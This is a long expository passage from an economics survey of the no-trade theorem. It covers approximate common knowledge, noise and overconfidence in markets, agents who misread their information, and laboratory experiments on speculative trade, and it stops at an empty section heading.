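Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, introduced a way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. An agent *p*-believes an event if they give it a probability of at least *p*. The event is common *p*-belief if it meets the usual definition of common knowledge with "*p*-believes" replacing "knows" throughout. When *p* is 1, this is common knowledge, apart from events of probability zero.

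When both agents in the bet are rational but each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is irrational, their rationality is common 90%-belief, but they are much less sure that the bet will take place. After learning "3 or 4", agent 1 gives *x* = 3 a probability of only 1/3, and so puts the chance that agent 2 will accept at 1/3 + (2/3 × 10%), or 40%. Trade is therefore not common *p*-belief for any *p* above 0.4.

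Aumann's agreement theorem weakens gradually as *p* falls. Monderer and Samet proved that if two people's posteriors are common *p*-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − *p*). Neeman (1996), in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade*, reports a tighter limit of 1 − *p*, or ten percentage points when *p* is 90%.

Extra information can destroy common *p*-belief. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, gives an example with a number drawn from 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each number is slightly less likely than the one before and 0 is very unlikely. With no further information, everyone is confident that the number is not 0, and confident that everyone else is too. Now suppose agent 1 learns which of the groups {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains the number, and agent 2 learns which of {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains it. If the number is 1, agent 2 thinks it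 is slightly more likely to be 0. If the number is 2, agent 1 thinks it is slightly more likely to be 1, in which case agent 2 would think 0 more likely. The same reasoning applies to every larger number, so it is never common *p*-belief, for any *p* of one half or more, that the number is not 0.

Morris therefore uses a weaker condition, which requires the event to be common *p*-belief either given all the agents' information or if they ignored some of it. This condition is necessary and sufficient for approximate versions of the agreement and no-trade theorems.

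Timing is another obstacle to common knowledge. Neeman suggests that two traders who shake hands on a deal instantly have common knowledge of it. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, point out that under the usual definition even a handshake doesn't create common knowledge, because everyone must learn the fact at exactly the same moment, and the time people take to perceive it is uncertain and varies slightly from person to person.

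Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition of common knowledge that ties knowledge to events instead of moments. When the sender sends a message, she must know that when the receiver gets it, he will know that she knew its contents when she sent it, and so on. Under this definition, a note carried by a pigeon that takes seven or eight hours can create common knowledge, as long as pigeons always arrive. They also prove an agreement theorem for this definition. The definition makes premise 6 attainable despite delays, but it does not help a trader who doubts that the other side is rational.

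Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, allow for small errors instead. Their definition of common knowledge has two tolerances, one for how precisely each person can tell that a situation has arisen, and one for how often the event fails to hold in that situation. They prove that disagreement stays limited when both tolerances are small, including when people communicate through noisy messages.

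### How large the trades can be

Neeman first considers two traders who are certain to be rational and who respond optimally to each other's actual strategies. If the starting allocation is efficient, neither can strictly gain from any trade that has a positive probability, even if the trade is not common knowledge. Neeman adds that common knowledge of rationality would not be enough for this result if traders could be wrong about each other's strategies, though they would probably correct such errors with experience.

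Neeman lets each trader act irrationally with a small probability, ρ. In his example, a trader reads the news on the way to work and places sensible orders on arriving at nine. If the trader is late, a junior colleague may buy an asset that should be sold. For trade to occur, it is enough that "some traders suspect that others may suspect" that someone is late, even if nobody is.

For any ρ above zero and any *p* below 1, Neeman constructs cases in which two risk-neutral traders both strictly want to trade, and their trade and their rationality are both common *p*-belief. The amount they trade can be arbitrarily large. These cases require the traders' information to overlap. Each trader must have a set of signals such that, when either trader's signal is in their own set, the other's is in theirs with probability at least *p*. But the overlap must never be perfect, or the trade would be common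 knowledge.

Tiny doubts can support large trades because high stakes can make up for the rarity of mistakes. With an ε of 0.1%, agent 1 gains only a tenth of a cent per accepted bet in the Milgrom–Stokey example. That gain comes entirely from random agents who accept at *x* = 4, where agent 1 wins 50 cents on average. If a contract paid agent 1 an average of $500 at that signal, the gain would be about a dollar per bet.

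Risk aversion limits this. Suppose the agents in the original bet can change the stake, random agents accept any stake, and everyone else has a constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01. An agent who sees a 10% chance that the other is random would ideally stake about $8. At 1%, the ideal stake is about $1. The expected gain grows in proportion to the stake, but the cost of the risk grows with its square. Neeman's general results have the same pattern:

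| What is fixed | What small doubts allow |
|---|---|
| Traders are risk-neutral and their information overlaps in the required way | Trades of any size |
| Traders have given risk-averse preferences and suitable information | Small trades |
| The size of the trade | That trade, if traders are sufficiently tolerant of risk |
| Traders' information, as *p* approaches 1 | Eventually no trade that is common *p*-belief |

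The last row agrees with *"Impossibility of speculation" theorems with noisy information* (Sonsino, 1995), which proves that a model with noisy information approaches the no-trade result as the noise goes to zero. Sonsino also finds that a fixed positive amount of noise can undo the result in many applications. According to Neeman, Sonsino's traders value a bet as if the other side were sure to accept it, while Neeman's traders allow for the possibility that it will refuse. The results also differ in whether *p* or the information is fixed first. For any fixed *p* below 1, Neeman can choose information that permits trade, but for any fixed information, trade disappears once *p* is close enough to 1.

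Neeman concludes that economists do not need noise traders to explain speculation. But the traders in the model have a common prior, which gives each of them a real chance of acting irrationally. If they met often enough, some would make the mistakes that the others hope to profit from. Neeman notes that different priors would make the model easier to interpret, because each trader could believe that only the others are fallible.

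### Imagined noise in prices

Ostrizek and Sartori (2024), in *The Noise is in The Mind*, apply a similar idea to a market. They start from Kyle's 1989 model and remove its noise traders. In the model, several informed, risk-averse traders each submit a schedule of how much they would buy or sell at every price, knowing that their orders move the price.

If the traders are rational, the model has no equilibrium. The problem resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's paradox, except that traders here get their signals free and decide whether to use them, rather than whether to buy them. Kyle, Obizhaeva and Wang (2016) observe in *Smooth Trading with Overconfidence and Market Power* that every trader could submit a schedule with no trade at any price, but the auctioneer would then have no meaningful price to announce.

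An equilibrium exists again if traders believe that noise affects the price, even slightly. When they respond only weakly to their signals, even a little imagined noise seems to them to hide the information in the price, so they have reason to rely more on their signals. With ten traders and very little perceived noise, the model's formulas imply that each trader treats the price as if it contained about four other traders' signals, when it contains nine.

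Trade shrinks as perceived noise falls. When the perceived noise is already small, halving it roughly halves the traders' response to their signals, so a tiny doubt about others' rationality produces an equilibrium with almost no trade.

Traders submit the same schedules whether the noise is real or imagined, though real noise would make prices more volatile. Ostrizek and Sartori think imagined noise is more plausible in one respect, because it does not have to be coordinated. The orders of many small real noise traders would largely cancel out unless something coordinated them, so the standard model needs either a very large noise trader or a hidden source of coordination.

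### How overconfident traders must be

If traders perceive no noise in the price, only large misperceptions can restore an equilibrium. One such misperception is overconfidence about the precision of one's own signal, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's error. With *N* traders, Ostrizek and Sartori find that each must overrate their own precision by a factor of more than

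2(*N* − 1) / (*N* − 2).

The factor is 4 with three traders and 2.25 with ten, and it approaches 2 as the number of traders grows. With only two traders, no amount of overconfidence is enough.

Kyle and colleagues obtain the same expression in a similar model, but there the square root of the precision ratio must exceed it, so the ratio must exceed the square of the expression.

| Number of traders | Minimum precision ratio in Ostrizek and Sartori | Minimum precision ratio in Kyle and colleagues |
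|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 5.06 |
| Very many | 2 | 4 |

The difference comes from how the two models define a signal. In Ostrizek and Sartori's model, a signal is the asset's value plus an error, and traders weight it in proportion to its precision. Kyle and colleagues rescale each signal so that its error has a variance of 1, which makes the weight proportional to the square root of precision. In both models, traders must weight their own signal more than 2(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 2) times as heavily as someone else's.

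The threshold is this high because traders hold back to avoid moving the price against themselves. If they are only slightly overconfident, each wants to hold back more than the others do, and no equilibrium with trade exists. Kyle and colleagues show that if traders ignored their effect on the price, any overconfidence would be enough to produce trade. When ten traders weight their own signals three times as heavily as other people's, each trades only a third of the way to the position they would choose if they ignored their effect on the price.

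Underestimating one's own effect on the price can replace overconfidence in Ostrizek and Sartori's model. With ten traders, each must think their own order moves the price less than 47% as much as an equal order from someone else. Real differences in skill could not replace overconfidence, because some traders would have to accept that their information was worse than average.

The limit of 2 applies to any large but finite number of traders. With infinitely many, overconfidence alone is not enough, because even very poor signals would together reveal the asset's value. Traders must also believe that other people's errors are correlated. This is one of the two cases in which Eyster and colleagues found that volume per trader persists in large markets.

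In Kyle and colleagues' model, each trader regards all the others much as Black regarded noise traders, as people who trade too much on poor information. The market can therefore have plenty of trade without designated noise traders.

### Whether experience would correct them

Fudenberg and Levine's result implies that trade based on false suspicion should eventually stop. How long this takes depends on what people can observe.

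Suppose the agents in the Milgrom–Stokey bet suspect that a tenth of the people they meet act randomly, but nobody does. They expect to win about 54% of their bets and actually win half. That gap would reach two standard errors after about 580 bets, or about 5,800 meetings. If each bet costs 5 cents, their average loss would be two standard errors from zero after about 1,600 bets.

Traders would learn much faster if they could see the signal and the other side's reply after every meeting. A rational agent 2 refuses at *x* = 1, 4 and 5, which together make up 70% of meetings, while a random agent accepts. After 29 refusals in a row at those signals, or about 41 meetings, a trader could reject at the usual 5% level the hypothesis that a tenth of people are random.

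Overconfidence should also be easy to detect if people learn what the asset was worth. A trader who overrates their precision by a factor of 2.25 will find that their squared errors are on average 2.25 times as large as expected. If the trader's belief were correct, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time after ten outcomes. In the continuous version of Kyle and colleagues' model, however, the signals concern a growth rate that nobody observes directly. They say a trader would take a long time to discover the mistake under plausible parameter values, and they assume traders never revise their beliefs about precision.

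Real markets contain some noise traders, so traders who suspect noise will not learn from experience that their suspicion is baseless. They can learn only that they have overestimated how much noise there is. Those who do not realise that others are suspicious too may fail to learn even this, because they may treat every acceptance as further evidence of noise, reasoning that a rational, risk-averse trader with no suspicions would have refused.

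## Agents who misread their own information

A trader can misread a private signal without placing random orders or overlooking what other people know. For example, someone might notice a warning when it comes but conclude nothing when none comes. The no-trade theorem rules out such errors, because premise 4 requires each trader's information to form a partition. But the result also holds under weaker assumptions, so people can make some of these errors and still have no reason to bet.

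### What a partition requires

For each state, list the states that the agent still considers possible. Call this list the agent's possibility set. The agent knows an event if it holds throughout that set. Hirase, in *No trade theorem in an S-4 logic model*, proves that possibility sets form a partition exactly when they meet three conditions:

- The agent never rules out the true state, so anything the agent knows is true.
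- An agent who knows something knows that they know it. In terms of sets, if the agent considers another state possible, the possibility set in that state lies inside the current one.
- An agent who does not know something knows that they do not know it. If the agent considers another state possible, the possibility set in that state contains the current one.

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021) illustrates a failure of the third condition. Suppose a decaying ozone layer would emit gamma rays. If scientists detected the rays, they would look for the cause and discover the decay. If the layer is intact, there are no rays, but the scientists never thought to look for them, so they remain unsure. Their possibility set is {decaying} when the layer is decaying and {decaying, intact} when it is intact. These sets overlap but differ,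 so they do not form a partition. When the layer is intact, the scientists do not know that it is decaying, and they do not know that they lack this knowledge, because they cannot rule out the state in which they would have it.

Samet (1990) argues in *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* that anyone with limited reasoning is likely to fail the third condition. Suppose propositions can be arbitrarily complex, but an agent can know only those below some level of complexity. When a proposition is too complex for the agent to know, the statement "I do not know this proposition" is at least as complex, so the agent cannot know that either. The agent can still meet the second condition, because knowing that you know something may be no more complex than knowing it.

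### Ignoring one report or two

Suppose a racing fan ignores bad news about a favourite horse, which is equally likely to be fit or injured. If the horse is fit, the fan knows it. If it is injured, the fan still thinks that both are possible. A bet pays the fan $1 if the horse is fit and costs 50 cents if it is injured.

The fan would like this bet even when the horse is injured, because it seems to offer an average gain of 25 cents. But a bookmaker who knew nothing about the horse would lose 25 cents on average by always taking the other side, and so would refuse. A bookmaker who knew the horse's condition would want to bet only when it was injured. The fan ignores the news itself but understands the bookmaker's strategy, and so would refuse. Geanakoplos proves that no other stakes would get them to speculate in equilibrium.

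Now suppose an analyst receives two reports on a company and ignores any that are bad. Everyone knows that at least one report is good. The analyst can bet a dollar that both are, against someone with no other information. Geanakoplos gives an example with the following numbers:

| Reports | Probability | What the analyst considers possible | Analyst's probability that both are good | Analyst's payoff |
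|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, bad | 2/7 | Both good; good, bad | 3/5 | −$1 |
| Both good | 3/7 | Both good | 1 | +$1 |
| Bad, good | 2/7 | Both good; bad, good | 3/5 | −$1 |

The analyst always expects to gain at least 20 cents, so they always accept the bet. The other side also always accepts, because it wins four times out of seven and gains 14 cents on average. The bet is common knowledge, even though both sides started with the same prior. The analyst has more information than the other side but loses money, because when they can recall only one good report, they fail to conclude that the other was bad.

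### Why agreement survives when speculation does not

The analyst meets the first two conditions for a partition but not the third. Samet proved that those two are enough for Aumann's agreement theorem to hold, as long as everything an agent knows in a given state follows from finitely many propositions. So the analyst and the other side can have common knowledge that they are betting, but not of two different probabilities for the same event. In the example, the other side always assigns probability 3/7 to both reports being good, while the analyst assigns 3/5 or 1 depending on the state, so the analyst's probability is not common knowledge.

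Suppose instead that the analyst gave some event the same probability, *q*, in every state. The event would then have probability *q* given "both good", and also given that the state is either "both good" or "good, bad". It must therefore have probability *q* given "good, bad" alone and, by the same reasoning, given "bad, good" alone. These three states do not overlap, so adding them up as in Aumann's proof gives *q* for all three together, which is the other side's probability.

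This subtraction does not preserve inequalities. The probability that both reports are good is above one half given "both good", and also given either "both good" or "good, bad", but it is zero given "good, bad" alone. A bet requires only inequalities, since each side has to think the odds are in their favour. *On the logic of "agreeing to disagree" type results* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1990) traces the difference between the two kinds of result to this step.

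Samet also shows that agreement can still hold when agents sometimes "know" things that are false. The second condition is enough by itself if agents always consider at least one state possible and the prior gives zero probability to every state in which an agent "knows" something false.

### How much error the theorem can withstand

Geanakoplos worked out exactly how far agents can misread their information before each result fails. His conditions for each result to hold use self-evident events, which are events that the agent always knows have occurred when they occur.

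An agent's information is balanced if, for every self-evident event, each possibility set can be given a weight so that the weights of the sets containing a state add up to 1 for any state in the event and 0 for any state outside it. The weights can be negative, but if none of them has to be, the information is positively balanced. In a partition, each set inside the event gets a weight of 1. The analyst's two larger sets also get a weight of 1, but both contain "both good", so the set containing only that state needs a weight of −1 to cancel the double counting. The analyst's information is therefore balanced but not positively balanced.

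Information is nested if, whenever two possibility sets overlap, one contains the other. The fan's sets are nested, but the analyst's are not. Geanakoplos compares nested information to the memory of someone who may remember more or fewer facts but always recalls them in the same order. The analyst has no such fixed order, and sometimes remembers only the first report and sometimes only the second.

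| Result | Condition on every agent's information, besides never ruling out the truth | Example of someone who fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot agree to disagree | Balanced | Game-show contestant |
| Agents cannot have common knowledge that they are speculating | Positively balanced | Analyst |
| Agents cannot speculate in equilibrium | Nested, and agents know what they know | Forgetful trader |

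The conditions become stricter from top to bottom, but even the strictest is weaker than requiring a partition. Geanakoplos also shows that the conditions are necessary. If one agent violates a condition, the corresponding result fails for some payoffs and some partner whose information forms a partition.

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks a door, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that has no prize behind it. A contestant who considers only that two doors are left gives the chosen door a probability of 1/2, whichever door the host opened. Someone who takes into account how the host chose gives it 1/3. These probabilities are the same in every state, so both can be common knowledge even though they differ.

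**The forgetful trader.** Geanakoplos's example has three equally likely states, *a*, *b* and *c*. A trader can accept a bet that loses $2 in *a* and *b* and wins $3 in *c*. In *b* the trader knows that *a* is impossible, but in *a* and *c* the trader cannot rule out any state. The trader therefore accepts only in *b*, expecting to gain 50 cents, and always loses $2. In *b* the trader does not realise that they know *a* is impossible, because they think the state might be *c*, where they would not know it. The other side is willing to offer the bet in every state but does not know when the trader will accept, so the trade is not common knowledge.

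The weights explain why common knowledge helps. An agent who accepts a bet in every state of a self-evident event expects to gain in each possibility set inside it. If the weights are positive, those gains add up to an expected gain over the whole event, so the agent would also accept the bet if they knew only that the event had occurred. The usual proof of the no-trade theorem then applies. A negative weight reverses one of the inequalities, so this argument fails, but the equalities in the agreement theorem still hold.

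Without common knowledge, the proof relies on the value of information. Geanakoplos shows that agents who meet the strictest condition do at least as well on average as they would by ignoring their information. They could ignore it and refuse every bet, which would lose them nothing, so they cannot lose on average. The average gains from a bet add up to zero, so nobody can gain on average either. The analyst and the forgetful trader would both have done better by ignoring their information.

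Hirase proves a no-trade result that needs neither the third condition nor common knowledge. It does require both sides to know that each would find the trade at least as good as not trading, even after learning the true state. The result is little help with speculation, because a bet has a loser in every state.

### Trade under unawareness

People may fail to draw a conclusion because they never considered the question. Economists often assume that someone unaware of an event does not know that it has occurred, and does not know that they do not know. Such a person's knowledge does not meet the third condition for a partition.

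*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) shows that this kind of unawareness can lead people with a common prior to trade. There are five equally likely states. An asset, *f*, pays $1, $5, $7, $5 and $1 in states 1 to 5, and the alternative, *g*, always pays $4. Suppose Bob owns *f* and Alice owns *g*.

| State | *f* pays | What Alice considers possible | Alice's expected value of *f* | Bob's expected value of *f* |
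|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | 1, 2 or 3 | $4.33 | $3.80 |
| 2 | $5 | 2 | $5.00 | $3.80 |
| 3 | $7 | 3 | $7.00 | $3.80 |
| 4 | $5 | 4 | $5.00 | $3.80 |
| 5 | $1 | 3, 4 or 5 | $4.33 | $3.80 |

Bob learns nothing and always prefers *g*, while Alice always prefers *f*. They therefore swap in every state, and Alice gives up $4 for an asset that pays $3.80 on average.

Alice reasons incorrectly in states 1 and 5. In state 1, she thinks the state could be 2 or 3, but she would have recognised either of those. Since she has not, the state must be 1, and she should keep her $4. In Fritz and Lederman's model, she is unaware of the distinction between states 2 and 3 when she is in state 1, so she does not notice that she would have recognised them. In state 5, she similarly fails to rule out states 3 and 4.

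The trade looks attractive in both cases because of state 3, where *f* pays the most. Compared with keeping $4 in each state, the trade gains a total of $1 over states 1, 2 and 3, and also over states 3, 4 and 5. But adding these two totals counts the $3 gain in state 3 twice. Over all five states, the trade loses $1 in total, or 20 cents on average.

Imperfect reasoning is not enough to produce trade, since correcting only one of Alice's errors would stop it. If she recognised state 5 but still made her mistake in state 1, she would want to swap only in states 1 to 4, where *f* pays $4.50 on average. Bob would realise this and refuse to sell for $4. Alice's possibility sets would also be nested, so by Geanakoplos's result no other bet would lead her and Bob to speculate in equilibrium.

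Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argued that models of this kind cannot represent unawareness, because reasonable assumptions about unawareness would imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything. Fritz and Lederman reply that this argument requires the assumptions to hold in every state, including those included only to describe what an agent considers possible. In their own models, the assumptions must hold only in states that represent real situations.

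### Public news without a known source

Bayes' rule requires people to know how likely a piece of news would be in each state. If a scientific panel announces that one of two forecasts is correct, most people don't know how likely the panel was to make that announcement. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2026) supposes that people then change their beliefs as little as possible, adopting the belief closest to their prior among those consistent with the news.

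People may measure the closeness of probability distributions differently. In one example, Alice and Bob have the same prior over three states, but Alice uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure from information theory, and Bob uses a related measure based on square roots.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Alice's distance from the prior | Bob's distance from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
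| Prior | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| First forecast | 30% | 37.5% | 32.5% | 0.02412 | 0.00593 |
| Second forecast | 33.5% | 40.5% | 26% | 0.02383 | 0.00609 |

Alice adopts the second forecast and Bob adopts the first. Both are risk-averse and start fully insured, with $5 in every state. After the announcement, both want to make a bet in which Bob pays Alice 30 cents in state 2 and Alice pays Bob 19 cents in the other two states. Neither has private information, so neither can learn anything from the other's acceptance. After allowing for risk, however, the bet is worth only about 0.6 cents to Alice and 0.3 cents to Bob, so a fee of one cent each would stop them from betting.

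They would agree after more ordinary news. If they learned that an event had occurred, both would follow Bayes' rule. They would also agree after hearing that an event's probability was 80%, or between 60% and 70%, because they could adjust its total probability without changing the relative odds of the states within it. The two forecasts change those odds in ways that the measures penalise differently.

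Dominiak and colleagues cite an experiment in which most people kept their beliefs when an AI system's recommendation was consistent with those beliefs. The result supports the idea that people avoid unnecessary changes to their beliefs, but the bet also requires people to disagree about which change is smallest.

Alice and Bob may not have made a mistake. Dominiak and colleagues prove that almost any way of responding to news is consistent with Bayes' rule, given suitable beliefs about how the news arises. Alice and Bob could therefore be Bayesians who disagree about when the panel would make its announcement, which would violate premise 3 instead of premise 4. Geanakoplos similarly notes that an agent who misreads signals behaves like one whose information forms a partition but whose prior is wrong. The analyst's bet then looks like any other bet between people with different priors. Describing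 the error itself is still useful because it explains where the unusual prior came from and which errors are harmless.

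## What laboratory tests of the theorem have found

Trading records rarely show why someone placed an order. In a laboratory, experimenters can remove most of the reasons for trading that are consistent with the theorem. They announce the probabilities so everyone can start from the same prior, and they decide what each person owns so nobody needs insurance or cash. Any remaining trade must come from boredom or from how the participants reason.

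### Markets where everyone values the asset equally

In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1983) ran three markets in which an asset paid the same amount to each of twelve traders. In one market, the asset paid 50, 240 or 490 units of experimental money, with equal probability. Each trader learned one amount that it would not pay. If the true amount was 240, half of the traders knew it was not 50 and expected 365 on average, while the other half knew it was not 490 and expected 145. Combining what the two halves knew was enough to identify the true amount.

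According to the published version (1988), prices in these markets came to reflect the pooled information. Rational traders would have had no reason to trade at those prices, but the participants did. This is weak evidence against the theorem, because participants did not know each other's payments and could have believed the asset was worth more to someone else. In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues failed to replicate the result about prices under the original conditions.

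### Learning not to trade

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues tested the theorem directly with 280 people in *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (2008). The asset was worth up to £1, and its value was the sum of two clues and random noise. Participants spent 30 rounds learning how the clues related to the value, then traded for 30 rounds in groups of eight. In each group, four people saw one clue and four saw the other, and each person named a buying price and a selling price. Whenever one person's buying price was at least as high as the selling price of someone with the other clue, those two traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

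In some sessions, each side of a trade also received a commission of 5 pence. This gave people a real reason to trade, so the theorem did not apply.

| Noise in the asset's value | Information | Commission | Pairs trading, rounds 1–5 | Pairs trading, rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One clue each | None | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Low | One clue each | 5p | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| High | One clue each | None | 28.5% | 19.6% |
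| High | One clue each | 5p | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| High | Both clues for everyone | None | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| High | Both clues for one side only | None | 23.5% | 11.5% |

At first, people traded about as often without a commission as with one, so they had not worked out the no-trade argument in advance. When noise was low, those without a commission then learned to stop trading. They learned mostly from losing money. After a round in which they lost money, participants without a commission widened the gap between their buying and selling prices by about 10 pence more than after a round without trades. With a commission, the difference was about 3 pence. This resembles the learning in Fudenberg and Levine's model, and the conditions favoured such learning because everyone knew that not trading would have earned them nothing.

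With high noise, trade fell less, perhaps because people found it harder to tell a bad strategy from bad luck. In the last five rounds, they traded as often without the commission as with it. Over the last 15 rounds, though, pairs whose clues were far apart traded significantly less often without the commission.

About 11% of pairs were still trading at the end even when everyone had the same information. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that participants may have disagreed about how the clues related to the value, made errors, or traded out of boredom because there was nothing else to do. Requiring trade to fall to zero is therefore too strict a benchmark for a laboratory test.

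Other experiments used bets much like the Milgrom–Stokey bet. Angrisani and colleagues report that Sonsino and co-authors (2002) found frequent betting that declined only slowly. Søvik (2004) repeated that study with higher stakes and asked participants to decide in advance what they would do after each signal. Participants bet much less, and their choices were consistent with two to four steps of reasoning. Because Søvik changed both the stakes and the procedure, it is unclear which reduced the betting.

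### Different trading rules

In *No Trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2007) paired 86 Princeton students as buyers and sellers for 20 rounds, with new partners and roles each time. Each student saw a private number from 0 to 100. The asset's value was the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers, depending on the session. In some sessions the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused it. In others both named prices at the same time and traded at the seller's price if the buyer's was at least as high.

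The two numbers determine the asset's value exactly, so attitudes to risk cannot explain trade here. If some sellers and some buyers would all trade at a given price, the seller with the highest number in that group could meet the buyer with the lowest. The buyer would then gain only if the asset were worth more than the price, and the seller only if it were worth less, so they could not both gain.

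| Asset's value | Pairs trading when the seller names a price | Pairs trading when both name prices |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two numbers | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| Lower number | 24.2% | 16.7% |
| Higher number | 30.8% | 21.7% |

The later journal version, by Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), reports slightly higher rates, from 19% to 35%. These rates are high given that the seller's number was higher than the buyer's in about half of the pairs, and even naive traders would rarely deal in those cases.

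Sellers lost money on average in five of the six versions. When the value was the average of the two numbers and the seller named a price, the fitted results imply that a seller whose number was 40 would ask for about 58. If every buyer accepted, the asset would be worth 45 on average and the seller would earn 13. But buyers typically accepted only if their own number was above 64. In those cases the asset was worth about 61 on average, so the seller lost about 3. At a price of 70, the seller could not have lost money.

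Cursed traders make this mistake. Carrillo and Palfrey found that a fully cursed equilibrium matched behaviour reasonably well when sellers named the price, but they could not solve the model for simultaneous prices. Cursedness does not obviously explain why buyers were more cautious when they could not see the seller's price. In other experiments, people have drawn better inferences from actions they could see than from ones they had to imagine.

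Carrillo and Palfrey found no clear sign of learning. Between the first and last ten rounds, trade fell in four versions of their experiment and rose in two. Angrisani and colleagues may have found a different result partly because their participants had more experience. In their low-noise sessions without a commission, trade fell from 26% of pairs in the first ten rounds to 19% in the next ten and 11% in the last ten. The decline would have looked modest if those sessions had stopped after 20 rounds, as Carrillo and Palfrey's did. Angrisani and colleagues' participants also faced four possible partners in each round instead of one, which gave them 120 pairings to learn from, compared with 20.

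### One swap and six decisions

These experiments show that people trade when they should not, but several kinds of mistake could produce the same trades. In *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, Magnani and Oprea (2026) designed a simpler game to distinguish these mistakes and ran it online with 250 people.

One player owns a red item and the other a blue item. One colour, chosen at random, is worth $10 and the other $2. Each player receives a separate clue about which colour is valuable, and each clue is right 70% of the time. The players then decide whether to swap. If both agree, they exchange items and each pays the experimenter a $2 fee.

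If you own the red item and your clue points to blue, that clue alone gives blue a 70% chance of being the valuable colour. Swapping would gain you $8 if blue is valuable and lose you $8 if red is, so you would expect to gain $3.20, or $1.20 after the $2 fee. But if the other player follows their own clue, they will agree to swap only if it points to red. The two clues then cancel out, and you would be paying $2 for an even chance of gaining or losing $8. Magnani and Oprea prove that no swap can happen in equilibrium, whatever the players' attitudes to risk, because each would only exchange one risky item for another just like it.

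Participants made two decisions in which they knew only their own clue and four in which they knew both. From the point of view of someone with the red item, the six decisions were:

| Own clue | Other player's clue | Mistakes that could lead to a swap | Share willing to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Hidden | Random error, overweighting one's own clue, failing to infer the other clue | 66% |
| Blue | Red | Random error, overweighting one's own clue | 32% |
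| Red | Blue | Random error | 18% |
| Red | Hidden | Random error | 10–20% |
| Red | Red | Random error | 10–20% |
| Blue | Blue | None needed, since swapping is as good as refusing | – |

In the last case the red owner would gain from a swap, but the blue owner should refuse, so the red owner's answer should not matter.

When the other player's clue was hidden, 66% of people with a blue clue agreed to swap. When they could see that the other clue was red, 32% agreed. Those who couldn't see it should have inferred that it was red from the other player's agreement to swap, so the difference of 34 percentage points measures failure to make that inference.

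When one player has a blue clue and the other has a red one, the two clues together give the same information about the items no matter who holds which. Yet 32% of players swapped when their own clue favoured swapping, and 18% did when only the other player's clue favoured it. The 14-point difference measures how many people gave their own clue too much weight. Agreeing to swap against one's own clue is hard to explain except as random error.

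Confusion about the rules explains little of the swapping. People who answered every comprehension question correctly on the first attempt swapped about as often as everyone else, though they made somewhat fewer random errors. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were slightly more willing to swap in the main decision. Magnani and Oprea suggest that participants may be deliberately saving effort, which would explain why ability does not help, but they did not test this directly.

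### How common and how strong each mistake was

Magnani and Oprea describe each of the three mistakes as a mental shortcut and measure its strength with one parameter. They estimate the three parameters together, assuming that people correctly anticipate how often others agree to swap.

| Shortcut | Share of participants using it | Strength needed for trade in equilibrium | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
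| Failing to infer the other clue (α) | 33–54% | 0.625 | 1.00 |
| Overweighting one's own clue (β) | 14–32% | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| Random error (γ) | 33% | Any amount produces some trade | 1.69 |

The figures are ranges because one shortcut can hide another. For example, someone who swaps at random may also overweight their own clue, but the lower figure leaves them out. Many people seem to have used more than one shortcut.

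The thresholds follow from the size of the fee. A swap gains or loses $8, so the other item must have at least a 62.5% chance of being the valuable one to cover the $2. The parameter α works like χ in cursed equilibrium. Someone with a blue clue believes that the chance is

0.7α + 0.5(1 − α) = 0.5 + 0.2α,

which reaches 62.5% when α is 0.625.

A clue that is right 70% of the time makes the colour it names 7/3 times as likely as the other. A player who overweights their own clue raises this ratio to the power β, but counts the other player's clue correctly. When the two clues conflict, the odds that the other item is valuable are therefore (7/3)^(β − 1). These odds must be at least 62.5 to 37.5, or 5/3, so β must be at least about 1.6.

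The estimated β is below its threshold, so overweighting one's own clue would not have sustained trade by itself. The estimated α is at its maximum, which means the typical participant ignored what the other player's agreement revealed. But its standard error is 0.40, so the estimate alone does not rule out values below 0.625. The drop from 66% to 32% is stronger evidence that people failed to make the inference from the other player's agreement.

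### Random error did not make trading profitable

In the Milgrom–Stokey bet, a few random agents can give rational agents a reason to trade. Participants in this experiment made random errors, so those who agreed to swap might have been responding sensibly to others' mistakes.

People's errors were too rare to justify swapping. People were about four times as likely to follow their clue as to go against it, so about 16% agreed to swap when their clue favoured keeping their item. If you own the red item, have a blue clue and meet such a person, their agreement leaves about a 59% chance that blue is valuable, which is below the 62.5% needed to cover the fee. You would break even only if the error rate were about 27%. Magnani and Oprea calculate that someone who agreed to swap after an unfavourable clue about their own item lost about 32 cents on average, including the times when the other player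 refused.

Participants could still have overestimated how randomly others acted. Magnani and Oprea checked this by asking them to predict a random participant's score on six reasoning puzzles. Those with the highest opinion of others' ability failed to infer the hidden clue just as often as everyone else. This counts against the kind of suspicion that supports trade in Neeman's model, although having a low opinion of someone's puzzle-solving is not quite the same as believing they trade at random.

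### Overconfidence did not predict trade

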